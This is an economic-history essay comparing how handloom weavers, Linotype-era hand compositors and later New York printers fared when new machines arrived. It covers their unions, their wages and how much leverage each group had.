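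In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he admitted that his opinion had changed considerably. In a letter that summer, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the hand weavers helped to change David Ricardo's mind about machinery. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819, when weavers were protesting loudly, and sat on a committee that heard how many workers could not live on their wages. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that nobody has found exactly when he changed his view. The timing also counts against their suggestion, because most of the distress Ricardo saw in 1819 and 1820 had causes other than the power loom. He may have blamed the power loom anyway, or he may have reached his conclusion by theory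 and found the weavers a convenient example. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues read Ricardo's chapter on machinery more cautiously. They think he still expected higher productivity to increase saving, and eventually the demand for labour.

When the Stockport petition came before the Commons on 30 May 1823, an MP named Philips argued that wages were highest where there was machinery. Hansard records that Ricardo, also an MP, replied that machinery could harm the working classes in general, because it put more people out of work than the growth in demand could absorb. But he refused to support any law against it, arguing that other countries would go on using machines and would undersell Britain in foreign markets. He said workers should improve their position through "a little forethought, a little prudence", by which he meant keeping down the supply of labour. A leading economist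 now agreed with the weavers that machines could hurt workers, but his agreement brought them no help.

### What the weavers tried

From what they knew of their trade, the weavers thought that employers were competing by cutting wages, so they asked for a legal minimum. In May 1808 the MP George Rose proposed one on their behalf. It would have set a minimum price for a given quantity of work, but only in places that had petitioned for it. Rose said that employers agreed, which Peel doubted. Cunningham sides with Rose in *The Industrial Revolution*, reporting that many employers would have welcomed some way of fixing a minimum. But speakers objected that manufacturers would dismiss workers. Rose, who did not much believe in the principle himself, withdrew the proposal the same day.

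Weavers went on strike that year. In February 1809 they petitioned again for a minimum wage, and Davies Giddy, who had opposed Rose's bill, called the proposal a ruinous principle before the House had considered it. A parliamentary committee rejected legal intervention in 1811.

The weavers then turned to the Statute of Artificers, a law from the reign of Elizabeth I that empowered magistrates to set wages, though they had long since stopped doing so. As Cunningham points out in *The Industrial Revolution*, the weavers only wanted magistrates to apply the existing law. Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813, despite petitions from Bolton and other Lancashire towns. Weavers held a great strike that year, and the authorities sent strikers to gaol.

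In 1818 weavers struck again, as part of a wave of strikes in the cotton district. *Tyranny, Work and Politics* (Hall, 1989) examines these strikes. Other trades were involved, and that August James Fielding appealed to the colliers of four towns east of Manchester. As Parliament kept refusing to act, the weavers' demands became more political, and many joined the campaign for wider voting rights. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for reform. Troops broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

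Weavers attacked the power looms in 1826, during a severe depression. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* estimates that hand weavers made up about 40 per cent of the people of east Lancashire, and that at least half of them had little or no work. Between 24 and 27 April, crowds set out to destroy every power loom in the area while leaving other property and people unharmed. According to the article, this was a political message from starving people whose petitions the government had ignored. That interpretation fits the crowds' restraint, though they may also have hoped that fewer power looms would mean more work. Whatever their motives, the weavers got little from the government.

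In 1834 and 1835 the weavers finally persuaded a committee of MPs to recommend a bill under which manufacturers would help set a minimum rate in each district. On 28 July 1835 Maxwell asked the Commons for leave to introduce it, and lost by 129 votes to 41. The committee had also been divided. Bowring, a member, said that only 25 of its 67 MPs were present for the decisive vote, which went 15 to 10.

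A royal commission then sent investigators to the weaving districts. Its final report, published in 1841, did not recommend a minimum wage either, and by then the number of hand weavers was already falling fast.

### Would a minimum wage have worked?

Supporters of the 1835 bill had a strong argument about fairness. Maxwell said the government already kept up the price of corn for landowners and protected manufacturers from foreign competition, and he asked why it should leave weavers unprotected. William Gillon, another MP, asked why Parliament could find twenty million pounds for West Indian slave owners but nothing for the weavers. Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, replied that a minimum wage would not remove any of the five causes of distress that the committee had listed.

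Bowring doubted that anyone could enforce a legal minimum rate. A starving weaver who could get work only at 9 shillings would take it, even if the legal rate was 10. Masters and weavers in Coventry had agreed on a table of prices and broken it within a week. He also warned that more expensive hand weaving would encourage manufacturers to buy power looms.

Allen's research supports that last warning. Horrocks's slow loom was profitable in 1803 only because hand weavers were so expensive. Allen calculates that if they had earned a labourer's wage, a power loom would have had to run nearly twice as fast to give investors an acceptable return. Inventors might have given up before building one that fast.

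Low wages seem to have delayed the power loom in Ulster's linen industry. The cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, but in the 1840s Ulster manufacturers still employed hand weavers, who worked for about a shilling a day. Famine and emigration then reduced the population, wages rose, and manufacturers introduced power looms. Allen's comparison does not prove that wages were the only reason, but wages are the most obvious difference between Ulster and Lancashire.

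A minimum wage high enough to help the weavers would therefore probably have sped up their replacement, at least on plain cloth. This gives the comprehension account some support, because although the weavers understood how employers undercut one another, many of them may not have seen that higher pay would make power looms more attractive to employers. A tax on power looms, which Gillon and some weavers wanted, would have dealt with that problem inside Britain. But it would not have answered Ricardo's objection about foreign competition, and Parliament was even less likely to pass it than a minimum wage.

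### Why the weavers had so little leverage

For most of this period employers could replace strikers, because there were too many weavers and many were close to starvation. Even a well-supported strike could last only as long as the strikers had food, and a family with no savings could run out within weeks.

Most weavers worked at home or in small workshops, in towns and villages across the cotton district. A strike needed most of the looms to stop at the same time, but the weavers had no factory gate to picket and could not easily tell whether a neighbour was secretly still weaving. They did organise petitions, which one MP said in 1835 had been signed by more than 112,000 people, but these cost employers nothing.

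Until 1824 the Combination Acts made this harder by banning workers from joining together to raise wages. Employers informally agreed not to hire workers who had left another firm in the same area, and the authorities did nothing about it. By 1835 unions had been legal for about ten years, and one opponent of the wage bill told the weavers to form them. But pay had continued to fall over those years, which suggests that the legal ban was not the main obstacle.

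Weavers had little political power to make up for this. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832. The Reform Act of that year gave factory owners more influence but left most workers without a vote. The reformed House of Commons then rejected the wage bill.

As mills took over more of the weaving, employers depended less on hand weavers as a group. The women who worked the power looms earned less per week than hand weavers at first, but this difference did not last. Allen uses a wage of 11 shillings for a power-loom weaver in 1818, more than the average hand weaver earned in 1820. But with an assistant, she could tend two looms for long factory hours, so each piece of cloth needed less labour. If every hand weaver had stopped work in 1833, the mills could still have supplied much of the market.

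None of these obstacles came from ignorance of the loom. Better foresight might have helped some weavers leave the trade early or choose a different remedy, but it would not have given them votes or made them harder to replace. On this evidence, the weavers' lack of leverage explains their defeat much better than a lack of understanding does.

### Why they stayed, and what happened to their children

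Some historians think the weavers stayed at the hand loom because they disliked factory discipline. Landes attributed the slow decline in their numbers to this dislike, and Eric Hobsbawm thought tens of thousands accepted starvation wages for much the same reason. Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, writes that even a weaver and his wife who were close to starving considered themselves superior to a domestic servant. In a passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he describes what a family lost by going into the mill. At home they had worked together, talked and sung at the loom, and eaten when they chose.

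Pride cannot be the whole explanation, because there were not enough other jobs. By Wood's figures, cotton factories employed 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and 56,000 in 1831. Even if hand weavers had taken all 45,000 new jobs, more than four in five of the 240,000 would have had to stay at the handloom. Bythell thought people could leave only slowly until factory work expanded in the 1820s. Maxwell told the Commons that farming already had too many workers and unions in other trades were keeping weavers out to protect their own wages. Parish relief also topped up some families' earnings, which helped them survive at the loom.

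Bowring thought that hand weavers should move to the power looms because they were "already half-trained to the work", and he knew of some who had done well by moving. But mill owners preferred women and young people, who accepted lower pay and were easier to discipline, so a middle-aged man had little chance of getting a job there, however well he understood the machine.

A weaver's children had a better chance than he did of finding other work. One MP complained in 1835 that weavers made the overcrowding in their trade worse by bringing up their children in it. They did so partly because small children could wind bobbins at home, older ones could work a second loom, and poor families needed the money. As the mills grew, more young people went there instead. Cotton factories employed 126,000 people in 1820 and 331,000 in 1850, while the number of hand weavers fell from 240,000 to 40,000.

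A weaver's daughter who went into a mill in the 1820s could probably earn more than her father did at the hand loom. But her father's pay was a low standard, and real pay in the cotton factories hardly rose between 1820 and about 1850. The hours were long, and the fast-growing mill towns suffered from cholera and typhoid. Some children did not live to benefit. The Open University article describes many early deaths in the parish records of east Lancashire from 1826, including children and teenagers. Thompson argued that the trade disappeared partly because weavers died and nobody replaced them. Other historians dispute this, and few have searched the records for evidence either way. Wood's wage series does not follow families across generations, so it cannot show how many weavers' children ended up better off than their parents had been in 1806.

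## Why did hand compositors keep their position when the Linotype arrived?

What happens to workers evidently depends on more than how many of them a machine can replace. Handloom weavers in 1820 faced a power loom that did the work of one to three people, and they fell into poverty. Some seventy years later, North American hand compositors faced the Linotype, which did the work of at least four. Yet the compositors who moved to the new machine earned about as much per day in 1904 as hand compositors had in 1891, and they worked two hours less a day.

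### Setting type by hand and by machine

Until the late 1880s compositors set type much as printers had in the sixteenth century. Burr (1993) describes the steps in *Defending "The Art Preservative"*. The compositor held a small tray, the composing stick, in one hand. With the other he picked metal letters one at a time from a case and placed them in the stick, upside down and from left to right. He then justified the line by adding blank pieces between the words until it exactly fitted the column width. The type from full sticks went into a larger tray, from which a printer took a trial print. A proofreader marked the errors, and the compositor picked out the wrong letters with a pointed tool.

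After printing, compositors had to put every letter back in its own compartment. This job, called distribution, took about a fifth of the time spent on setting and distributing type, according to *Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing* (Kjaer, 1929), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Inventors had produced more than a hundred typesetting machines by 1885, but many of them needed one worker at the keys and another to justify the lines, and some needed a separate machine for distribution. American newspaper publishers tested three rival machines in Chicago in October 1891. The fastest, the McMillan, set 4,040 ems an hour (an em is a square as wide as the type is high). But the publishers marked it down because it took three skilled workers to run, according to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *October 12*.

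Ottmar Mergenthaler, a German-born engineer in Baltimore, developed the Linotype, and the *New York Tribune* began using it in July 1886. A single operator typed at a keyboard, and each key released a small brass mould of a letter from a magazine at the top of the machine. The moulds lined up side by side, with adjustable spaces between the words. At the end of the line the operator pressed a lever, and the machine widened the spaces to justify the line. It then filled the moulds with molten metal to cast a slug, a solid bar with the whole line of type along its edge.

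The machine then carried the moulds back to the top while the operator typed the next line. The Library of Congress' *The Linotype* (2022) explains that each letter's mould had its own pattern of notches, so it dropped into the right part of the magazine. Printers melted down the used slugs, so nobody had to distribute type. The main drawback was that adding even a comma meant casting the whole line again. The design was nearly complete by 1890, and newspapers kept using it until computer typesetting replaced it in the 1960s and 1970s.

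In 1896, setting four newspaper pages took an average of 350 hours in five composing rooms that used only hand labour, but 57 hours in five rooms with typesetting machines. Kjaer found that the labour cost fell proportionally less, from about $72 to $34. Machine operators earned much more per hour than the hand compositors in this comparison, though offices that still set all their type by hand in 1896 may have been in places where wages were low.

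### How many compositors could it have displaced?

In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), the economist George Barnett estimated how many hand compositors the Linotype could have displaced in the United States and Canada. He first published this study in 1904 and later used it as the starting point for a general theory of machines and skill. He took the 8,618 Linotypes the manufacturer had built by the end of 1903, subtracted exports and machines no longer in use, and estimated that about 7,500 were running on 1 January 1904.

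A Linotype operator set at least 4,000 ems an hour and a hand compositor no more than 1,000 on average, so each machine did the work of four people. Many offices ran their machines two or three shifts, and the trade had about 150 operators for every 100 machines. But operators worked about eight hours a day, compared with ten for hand compositors before them.

| Step | Calculation | Hand compositors the machines could replace |
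|---|---|---|
| Each machine does the work of four people | 7,500 × 4 | 30,000 |
| Add the extra shifts | 30,000 × 1.5 | 45,000 |
| Allow for the shorter day | 45,000 × 0.8 | 36,000 |

The result may be too low. Kjaer put the average speed of hand setting at only about 750 ems an hour, and the same calculation with that figure gives 48,000.

Far fewer people actually lost their jobs. In 1895 William Ferguson, the secretary of the New York printers' union, reported to the state's labour commissioner on 15 offices that had installed 293 Linotypes. They had employed 1,512 printers before the machines arrived and 968 afterwards, a loss of 544 jobs (36 per cent), or fewer than two per machine.

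Barnett thought hand compositors kept their position mainly because publishers put their own compositors in charge of the machines. Between 300 and 400 of the remaining printers had moved to the keyboard, so hand setting had lost roughly 850 to 950 jobs, about three per machine. The operators were also still learning, and averaged only 3,445 ems an hour. The count may miss some losses. Before the machines came, the offices had used 396 substitutes to fill in for regular printers, and the published figures do not record how many of them kept their work.

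### Why the jobs came back

The worst years for hand compositors were 1894 to 1896. Nearly a third of the Linotypes built by 1903 came out in those three years, mostly for newspaper publishers who wanted to cut costs, and a business depression left dismissed printers with few other openings. From 1897, according to Barnett, growing demand for print created more jobs than new machines removed.

Newspapers themselves created part of the new demand. Because hand setting was expensive, many had been filling space with ready-made columns bought as metal plates. With a Linotype they could afford to set their own text again. Editors became more willing to discard stories already in type, and publishers added machines to set more text in the last few hours before printing. Competition then led publishers to print bigger papers. At one typical newspaper that Kjaer studied, the daily issue grew from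 12 pages in 1896 to 24 in 1916.

Printers of books and commercial work passed much of the saving on to their customers, who ordered more. A trade journal complained in 1896 that employers were foolishly giving the public "advantages which should accrue to them" and guessed that fewer than one in ten firms with typesetting machines were making more profit than before.

The evidence that employment fully recovered is fairly good but indirect. Barnett had no count of printers across the whole trade before and after the Linotype. He relied partly on the union's journal, where complaints about displacement became much rarer after 1896. He also relied on the general opinion of printers and publishers, who thought that newspapers that introduced Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as before. Kjaer also concluded that the industry soon absorbed the displaced workers. Census figures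 show 40 per cent more wage earners in newspaper and periodical production in 1919 than in 1889, although these include workers who did not set type. Totals like these cannot show whether a newspaper that employed as many printers in 1900 as in 1894 had rehired the men it dismissed.

Demand for cotton cloth had grown too, but it did not save the weavers, because mill owners hired other people to run the power looms. American publishers who wanted more pages, by contrast, usually hired printers.

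### Pay, hours and effort

Before the Linotype, most newspapers paid compositors a fixed price per thousand ems. Machine operators usually received a weekly wage. To compare the two, Barnett assumed that a hand compositor set 1,000 ems an hour, which made the price per thousand equal to an hourly wage. The table averages the union rates he collected for the ten largest American cities. The hourly figures for 1904 come from dividing each city's weekly wage by its weekly hours.

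| | Day work | Night work |
|---|---|---|
| Hand compositor's hourly pay, 1891 | 39.6 cents | 44.2 cents |
| Machine operator's hourly pay, 1904 | 49.1 cents | 55.4 cents |
| Rise in hourly pay | 24% | 25% |
| Hand compositor's pay for ten hours, 1891 | $3.96 | $4.42 |
| Machine operator's pay for eight hours, 1904 | $3.93 | $4.43 |

At these rates, operators took their gain almost entirely as free time, but their pay may have risen too. If hand compositors averaged 750 ems an hour, as Kjaer thought, they earned about $3 for a ten-hour day in 1891, and operators earned about a third more per day. Compositors on big-city newspapers were probably faster than average, so the true rise in pay may lie somewhere between almost nothing and a third. Many operators also earned more than the union minimum. In a 1903 wage dispute in New York, the union argued that half the city's newspaper operators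 did.

Publishers hardly resisted the eight-hour day. A newspaper needs most of its typesetters just before it goes to press, and machine setting was cheap enough for a publisher to employ more people then and send them home sooner. By 1904 probably 80 to 90 per cent of union operators in the United States worked 48 hours a week or less. Other printers in the same rooms usually got the shorter day too.

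Work also became steadier. When type was set by hand, an employer could profit from taking on many apprentices, because boys were cheap and soon learned to set plain text. The trade had produced more printers than it needed, and some tramped from town to town looking for work. The Linotype took over the plain text, so employers had less reason to take on boys. By 1904 the "tramp printer" had almost disappeared. The weavers' trade, by contrast, had grown more crowded even as pay collapsed.

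These gains came with harder work. Barnett reports that operators universally found the machine more exhausting than hand setting. In 1893 the union banned employers' output quotas and bonuses for speed. It repealed the ban on bonuses a year later and the ban on quotas in 1903, after most newspapers had imposed quotas anyway. New York's minimum for a competent operator rose from 18,000 ems per eight-hour day in 1894 to 24,000 in 1904.

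### The union's policy

Most of the affected compositors belonged to the International Typographical Union, which covered the United States and Canada. The union decided early not to fight the machine. At its 1888 convention, when fewer than a hundred Linotypes were running, delegates voted to recognise typesetting machines and to seek the same pay for operators as for hand compositors. The 1889 convention ruled that only "practical printers" should run the machines in union offices. Many printers were reluctant, so the 1890 convention urged them to learn.

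A compositor learning the Linotype produced little in the first few weeks. Local unions therefore agreed to "learners' scales", lower rates of pay for a limited training period, which made it cheaper for a publisher to train his own compositors. Some of the larger local unions bought or rented machines for members to practise on. A few refused to offer reasonable learners' rates, and the national officers pressed them to reconsider.

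An 1894 union rule let indentured apprentices use the Linotype only in the last six weeks of their training, and only on full pay. According to Barnett, the members wanted to save the places for displaced compositors, who had to learn the machine or leave the trade. Apprentices were younger and more adaptable and would have been strong competitors. Once most displaced men had found a place or left the trade, the union relaxed the rule, and from 1903 apprentices could work on the machines for their last three months at learners' pay.

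The union also refused to protect hand setting by lowering its price. Its president, William Prescott, told the 1894 convention that hand compositors would have to accept pay cuts of 40 to 60 per cent to compete, and that almost any unskilled job would then pay better. Some displaced men tried to compete anyway by forming partnerships that sold ready-set type to publishers at low prices, or by starting small cooperative newspapers. The local unions mostly tolerated this, but they rarely lowered the official rate.

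Very few compositors tried to keep the machine out. Printers in Kansas used political influence to delay it at the state printing office, and a few small local unions refused for a while to set a pay rate for operators. The locals could not legally strike over the machine without the national board's approval, and the board wanted them to accept it.

### What the compositors understood

In February 1891 the Indianapolis local union sent two members to New York to watch typesetting machines at work. They found that Linotype operators averaged 3,000 ems an hour, and they believed 4,000 was possible. This forecast was good but slightly cautious, as the New York average reached 3,445 by 1895 and experienced operators later set 4,000 to 5,000. The two men recommended paying operators by time rather than output and giving them shorter hours than hand compositors.

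Their report appeared as a pamphlet and in the union's journal, and Barnett thought it strongly influenced the national convention that June. Delegates adopted both recommendations and set eight hours as the longest working day. They argued that nobody yet knew enough about fair output to set a fair piece rate, and that machine work was more tiring. The union dropped both rules in 1893 to give local branches more freedom, but most local agreements still followed them.

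The report is good evidence that at least the union's leaders had system understanding. The manufacturer had built only 235 Linotypes by the end of 1890, but three years before the worst job losses, the two delegates who inspected the machine had a fair idea of how fast it would become and what terms to ask for. Few weavers seem to have had such foresight about the power loom. The delegates' foresight does not prove that most compositors shared it, and the early reluctance to operate the machines suggests that many did not.

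The evidence that mechanical understanding helped compositors keep their position is weaker. The Library of Congress describes operators as people who knew their machines "inside and out". But Kjaer found that newspapers with four or more machines usually employed machinists to adjust and repair them, and that the operator was "not concerned with the mechanical functions". In smaller offices, one of the operators usually did both jobs. A 1901 union count reproduced by Burr lists 730 of these operator-machinists and about 7,200 ordinary operators. Most operators could therefore earn good wages without being able to repair the Linotype.

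### The men who could not keep up

The people who stayed out of work were mainly older compositors who lost their places because they could not reach the required speed at the keyboard. They probably knew as much about setting type as anyone in the trade. But many had spent years setting only plain newspaper text, so they could not easily switch to advertisements or fancy printing, which offices still set by hand. Some moved to small towns that had no machines yet, and others left printing.

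Nobody counted the hand compositors who lost work when the Linotype arrived. The nearest figures come from a separate union of German-language printers in the United States, which had about 1,300 members. A fifth of them were unemployed in October 1893, and the union paid more than $17,000 in unemployment benefits in the months just before and after. Barnett thought the rate was lower in the International Typographical Union but still very high, and he blamed the depression as well as the machine.

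The larger union paid no unemployment benefit. Instead, members with regular jobs gave up some of their shifts to those without, and several cities limited everyone to five days' work a week. Displaced men crowded into the remaining hand offices as substitutes, but as those offices installed machines too, there was less and less work to share. Barnett doubted that benefits would have helped the older men much, because they had to leave the trade sooner or later. Benefits could still have spared them some hardship while they looked for other work.

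### Did the union save them, or their skill?

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, told a federal commission that the printers had avoided "wholesale disaster" because they had a strong union that employers recognised. D. F. Kennedy, an organiser for the federation, said that typists would be running the machines if the union had not compelled employers to use typesetters.

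Barnett agreed that the union was strong, since it controlled most of the larger newspaper offices and a boycott could hurt a newspaper badly. But he did not think that force alone could make employers keep paying skilled men for work that cheaper workers could do. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Non-union offices were free to hire anyone, yet nearly all chose printers, as did employers in other countries that adopted the Linotype. He also reasoned that a rule that made no economic sense would have worked best at the start and then weakened. Instead, the union's share of male operators rose from 92 per cent in 1901 to about 94 per cent in 1904.

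Barnett thought hand compositors kept their position because a Linotype produced only as much as its operator's skill allowed, whereas many machines reduce the worker to tending them. A compositor could use everything he already knew except where each letter lay in the case, though he had to learn the keyboard and think much faster. In Barnett's view, the union's real achievement was to get its members a chance to prove that they were more profitable than unskilled workers.

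His best evidence is the behaviour of non-union offices, but the union influenced those offices too. He himself pointed out that the big union newspapers trained expert operators, whom smaller employers could then hire. Because the union had reserved that training for printers, an employer looking for an experienced operator would usually have found a printer.

### Women at the keyboard

The union's treatment of women also suggests that the union mattered. In 1854 it resolved not to encourage the employment of women as compositors. It chartered a women's branch in New York in 1869 but decided in 1873 to charter no more. Women could still join the men's branches, but few did. In 1889 the Toronto branch counted 35 women and 595 men working as compositors in the city.

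Employers seldom trained women properly. Stewart Dunlop, a Toronto printer, told a royal commission in the late 1880s that employers had women set type immediately, without the apprenticeship that boys received. Hugh Graham, who owned the *Montreal Star*, told the same commission that women were worth less than men on the whole, although he paid his best woman 29 cents per thousand ems and his best men 30.

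Women made up about 15 per cent of American printers and compositors in 1900 but only 5 per cent of machine operators in 1904. Barnett inferred from this that publishers did not want cheaper labour at the machines, but Burr describes several Toronto publishers who clearly wanted it. In October 1892 the owner of the *News* refused to pay the union's new rate for operators, locked out his compositors and hired non-union operators, several of them women. The settlement required him to take on union men as learners at $12 a week. A learner who reached 2,000 ems an hour within six weeks moved up to $14 and replaced a non-union operator.

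So the owner had already found people to run his machines, and the union made him replace them with men who had yet to learn. Three more Toronto firms fought the union over women operators between 1892 and 1895, and the union won two of the disputes. In the last dispute, the branch expelled a union member, Margaret Aitken, who had kept working through the strike. She explained that she had lost money and that a woman could not find another job as easily as a man.

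The union's 1901 count allows a rough test of how much its rules mattered. Women were 166 of about 6,570 union operators (2.5 per cent) and 99 of about 660 non-union operators (15 per cent). The second figure matches women's share of printing as a whole, but it is uncertain because the count probably missed many non-union operators. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that where the union had less control, women got machine work about as often as other printing work.

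Barnett and Gompers therefore each seem to be partly right. Most non-union operators were still men, and the women among them may well have been trained compositors, so these figures do not show that publishers could do without a printer's skill. Skill can explain why publishers wanted compositors, but not why they so rarely hired women who had it, or why displaced men had first claim on the training. In both explanations the compositors had leverage, because publishers needed either their skill or their union's cooperation.

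### Heavier losses in Melbourne

In the Linotype's early years, 15 New York offices cut more than a third of their printers. Burr's claim that very little displacement of men by machines occurred is therefore too strong for that period, though it may be fair for the North American trade as a whole by 1901. The cuts were deeper in Melbourne. According to the city's Old Treasury Building museum, the *Herald* installed Linotypes in 1895 and the other daily papers soon followed. *The Age* immediately reduced its staff from 120 to 44, a cut of 63 per cent, and *The Argus* went down to 20.

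Melbourne's compositors had the same skill as their American counterparts, and their unions similarly insisted that only men who had trained as compositors could work the Linotype. The trade stayed closed to women. But Australia was in a deep depression, and publishers used the machines to save money, with each one replacing five or six hand compositors. The figures cover the first round of dismissals, so some of the men may have found printing work again when business improved, as many Americans did after 1896.

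The men who stayed were very well paid. In 1926 Linotype operators at the Melbourne *Herald* averaged £12 to £14 a week, about three times the basic wage for men. Even when skill and a strong union made the remaining jobs very good, publishers did not have to keep more compositors than they needed.

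## Why did the same craft lose its position to computer typesetting?

New York's printers worked the Linotype for about ninety years, and the *New York Times* stopped using it in July 1978. *Cold Type* (Hochwald, 1988), an anthropologist's study of the city's newspaper workers, describes the last operators competing to show a visitor how fast and accurately they could set type. Discarded machines were piling up behind a partition for a scrap dealer. The operators had already trained on the computer equipment that replaced the Linotype and were guaranteed work for life, but the newspaper had less and less for them to do.

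### From the Linotype to the reporter's keyboard

A Linotype operator copied other people's text and decided where each line should end. The teletypesetter moved this work away from the casting machine. A typist punched a pattern of holes into a paper tape for each letter, and a device on the Linotype read the holes and released the right moulds. Freeman (2021) points out in *A Useful and Remunerative Job* that the tape could even come from outside the newspaper's building. Someone still had to copy the text and judge the line endings, but that person no longer had to be a printer in the newspaper's composing room.

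Phototypesetting, also called "cold type", replaced the Linotype's hot metal with photography. The machine shone light through a small image of each letter onto photographic paper. Printers cut the developed paper into columns, pasted them onto a page-sized sheet, and photographed the sheet to make the printing plate. This changed how printers put a page together, but somebody still had to type in the words.

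Computers then took over deciding where each line ended. A program added up the widths of the letters and spaces until a line was full, then adjusted the spaces or hyphenated the last word. A typist could now enter a whole story without thinking about column width.

Finally, reporters began typing their stories straight into the computer. Copy editors corrected them on screen, and the clerks who took classified advertisements by telephone typed those in too. British newspapers called this "single keystroking" because nobody typed the text a second time.

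Newspapers therefore stopped needing a printer's skill at the keyboard before they stopped needing the labour. Once a program could decide where each line ended, any good typist could set type, but somebody still had to retype every story. A strong union could claim that job for its members, as the printers had done with the Linotype. The job disappeared when the reporter's own keystrokes set the type. Pasting up pages still took care and a good eye, but editors would soon be able to arrange whole pages on a screen.

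### The strike of 1962–63

In the early 1960s, New York's newspaper printers, members of Local 6 of the International Typographical Union ("Big Six"), had unusual control over their work. Their foremen were union members, regular printers could hire their own substitutes, and publishers brought in new equipment only after negotiating with the union. The union's rules also protected useless work. According to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019), printers reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print, then melted the new type down.

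Publishers had already practised doing without typesetters. TIME's *Manhattan Project* describes how the *New York Times*, expecting a strike, produced a 48-page trial edition on Vari-Type machines, a kind of typewriter. It looked much like the normal paper, but the *Times* had to hire 350 typists and other staff, at an estimated $20,000 a week.

In 1962 the publishers wanted more freedom to use punched tape and convert to cold type. Bertram Powers, the new president of Local 6, organised an alliance of ten newspaper unions. On 8 December the printers struck several New York daily papers, and the publishers of the others locked out their workers. The printers could afford a long strike because union members across the country gave up 3 per cent of their earnings to help support them. When the publishers hinted in January that they might print without Local 6, 25,000 people surrounded the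 *Times* building. The *New York Post* broke with the other publishers in late February, and the strike ended after 114 days.

The settlement strictly limited the use of tape, banned layoffs caused by it and gave the printers a share of the savings. The printers also won better pay and a slightly shorter week. In WNYC Studios' *Great Newspaper Strike 1962-1963*, the journalist Scott Sherman argues that they won the strike but "lost the war", because they let publishers bring computerised typesetting into the composing rooms.

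Later events suggest that the printers had not yet lost their position. When the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the savings in wages, and the paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*. In 1965 the publishers bargained away their right to introduce new forms of automation. The printers had delayed the computer for about a decade, but they had also harmed the industry that employed them. The 1962–63 strike hastened the closure of one paper, the *New York Mirror*, according to TIME's *Settlement in New York*.

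### The agreement of 1974

In September 1973 Powers went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice to inspect the latest phototypesetting equipment. According to History of Information, he asked a salesman whether one machine was worthwhile, and the salesman answered that it was worthwhile enough to make union printers irrelevant.

The following May the *Daily News* printed two million copies a day without its printers. Freeman describes a slowdown by the printers followed by an 18-day lockout, while History of Information calls the dispute a strike. In History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, a 1981 interview, *Daily News* printer Helen Zalph recalled that members of other unions crossed the printers' picket lines and that some did the printers' work.

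The eleven-year contract that followed guaranteed lifetime jobs to all 1,800 regular and substitute printers at the *Daily News* and the *Times*. In exchange, the publishers won an unlimited right to automate. They could also drop old work rules, ignore seniority when choosing people to retrain, and leave jobs unfilled when printers left. To reduce the surplus of printers, they offered a $2,500 bonus for retiring and gave each printer six months of paid leave. The union's members approved the contract by 1,009 to 41, as TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported.

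Zalph called the contract "just kind of a miracle". It is surprising that the publishers agreed to it, when one of them had just shown that it could print without the union. The concession of 1965 may help explain it, because the publishers still wanted the union's consent to automate even if they did not need its members' labour. They also could not be sure that other unions would keep crossing the printers' picket lines. The promise would get cheaper every year, since the publishers did not have to replace anyone who retired or died. If this is right, the printers' remaining leverage in 1974 came less from their work than from their ability to hold up a change that would save the publishers a great deal of money.

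### What the printers understood

New York's printers anticipated computer typesetting, whereas most weavers seem to have had little warning of what the power loom would do to them. The printers struck over automation in 1962, sixteen years before the *Times* stopped using Linotypes, and their president had looked at the new machines himself before the dispute that settled the matter. Hochwald and a colleague interviewed 35 printers, most of them after the change, so what those printers said about it may partly reflect hindsight, but the strike of 1962–63 is evidence from before the change.

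They also learned to run the new equipment. The union insisted that every printer with a guaranteed job train in all the phototypesetting and computer processes, so that managers could not later claim to need outside specialists. Typists taught the basic course, which took six to eight weeks. The printers, most of whom had served apprenticeships of four to six years, were scornful of being taught by typists.

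There is less evidence that printers understood these machines. A few machinists in each composing room serviced the equipment, as they had serviced the Linotypes, but the interviews give little sign that ordinary printers could explain how the program worked. They knew very well what it had to do, because they had made the same decisions about type for decades. Zalph said that printers no longer had to know a typeface or a type size, because "the computer knows it".

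Understanding the software would not have brought back the printers' old work, because even a printer who could have written the hyphenation program would have had no stories to copy. A defender of the comprehension account could still argue that control passed to the people who understood the software, and some of the new technical jobs did go to programmers, who earned about as much as the printers.

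### What they kept and what they lost

The contract guaranteed the printers their existing wage scale and automatic cost-of-living increases. Hochwald found that printers, journalists and computer staff at the newspapers all earned between about $25,000 and $40,000 a year. The printers were 62 years old on average, and 18 of the 35 could have retired, but their wages were about double what their pensions would have been. According to Hochwald, money was not the only reason they stayed. Rogers and Friedman (1980), in *Printers face automation*, studied how the new technology affected printers' work and retirement, including how those who left early differed from those who stayed.

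Printers lost much of their work to computer typesetting. By 1981, Zalph said, the *Daily News* had half as many printers as when it started the new system, and they were doing almost double the work. Even so, she and her colleagues accepted that the paper did not need that many people. Former Linotype operators typed advertisements, and others pasted up pages. In one composing room, printers took turns clocking in and going home, and colleagues clocked them out at the end of the shift.

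Hochwald considered this idleness a sharper break with the past than the loss of craft skills. The printers told her that uncertainty about their jobs affected them most. Their jobs were guaranteed for life, but the contract did not guarantee the union's right to bargain for them, so they worried about what would happen when the contract expired. One printer, who had worked on the railways during the First World War, compared printers to the firemen who lost their jobs when diesel engines replaced steam.

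The printers also lost status. Their union had kept women out of the composing room for much of its history, and many of the men now felt that they were doing women's work. One told Hochwald that "any high school girl" could do his job. But a printer with 48 years in the composing room preferred the new machines because they were cleaner and more interesting.

With computer typesetting, the union still had rules about who could do which job, but it could no longer enforce them. Zalph remembered printers chasing away anyone from another trade who touched a piece of hot metal. With computers, printers could not see whether a reporter at another terminal had corrected a story that was supposed to go to a union proofreader.

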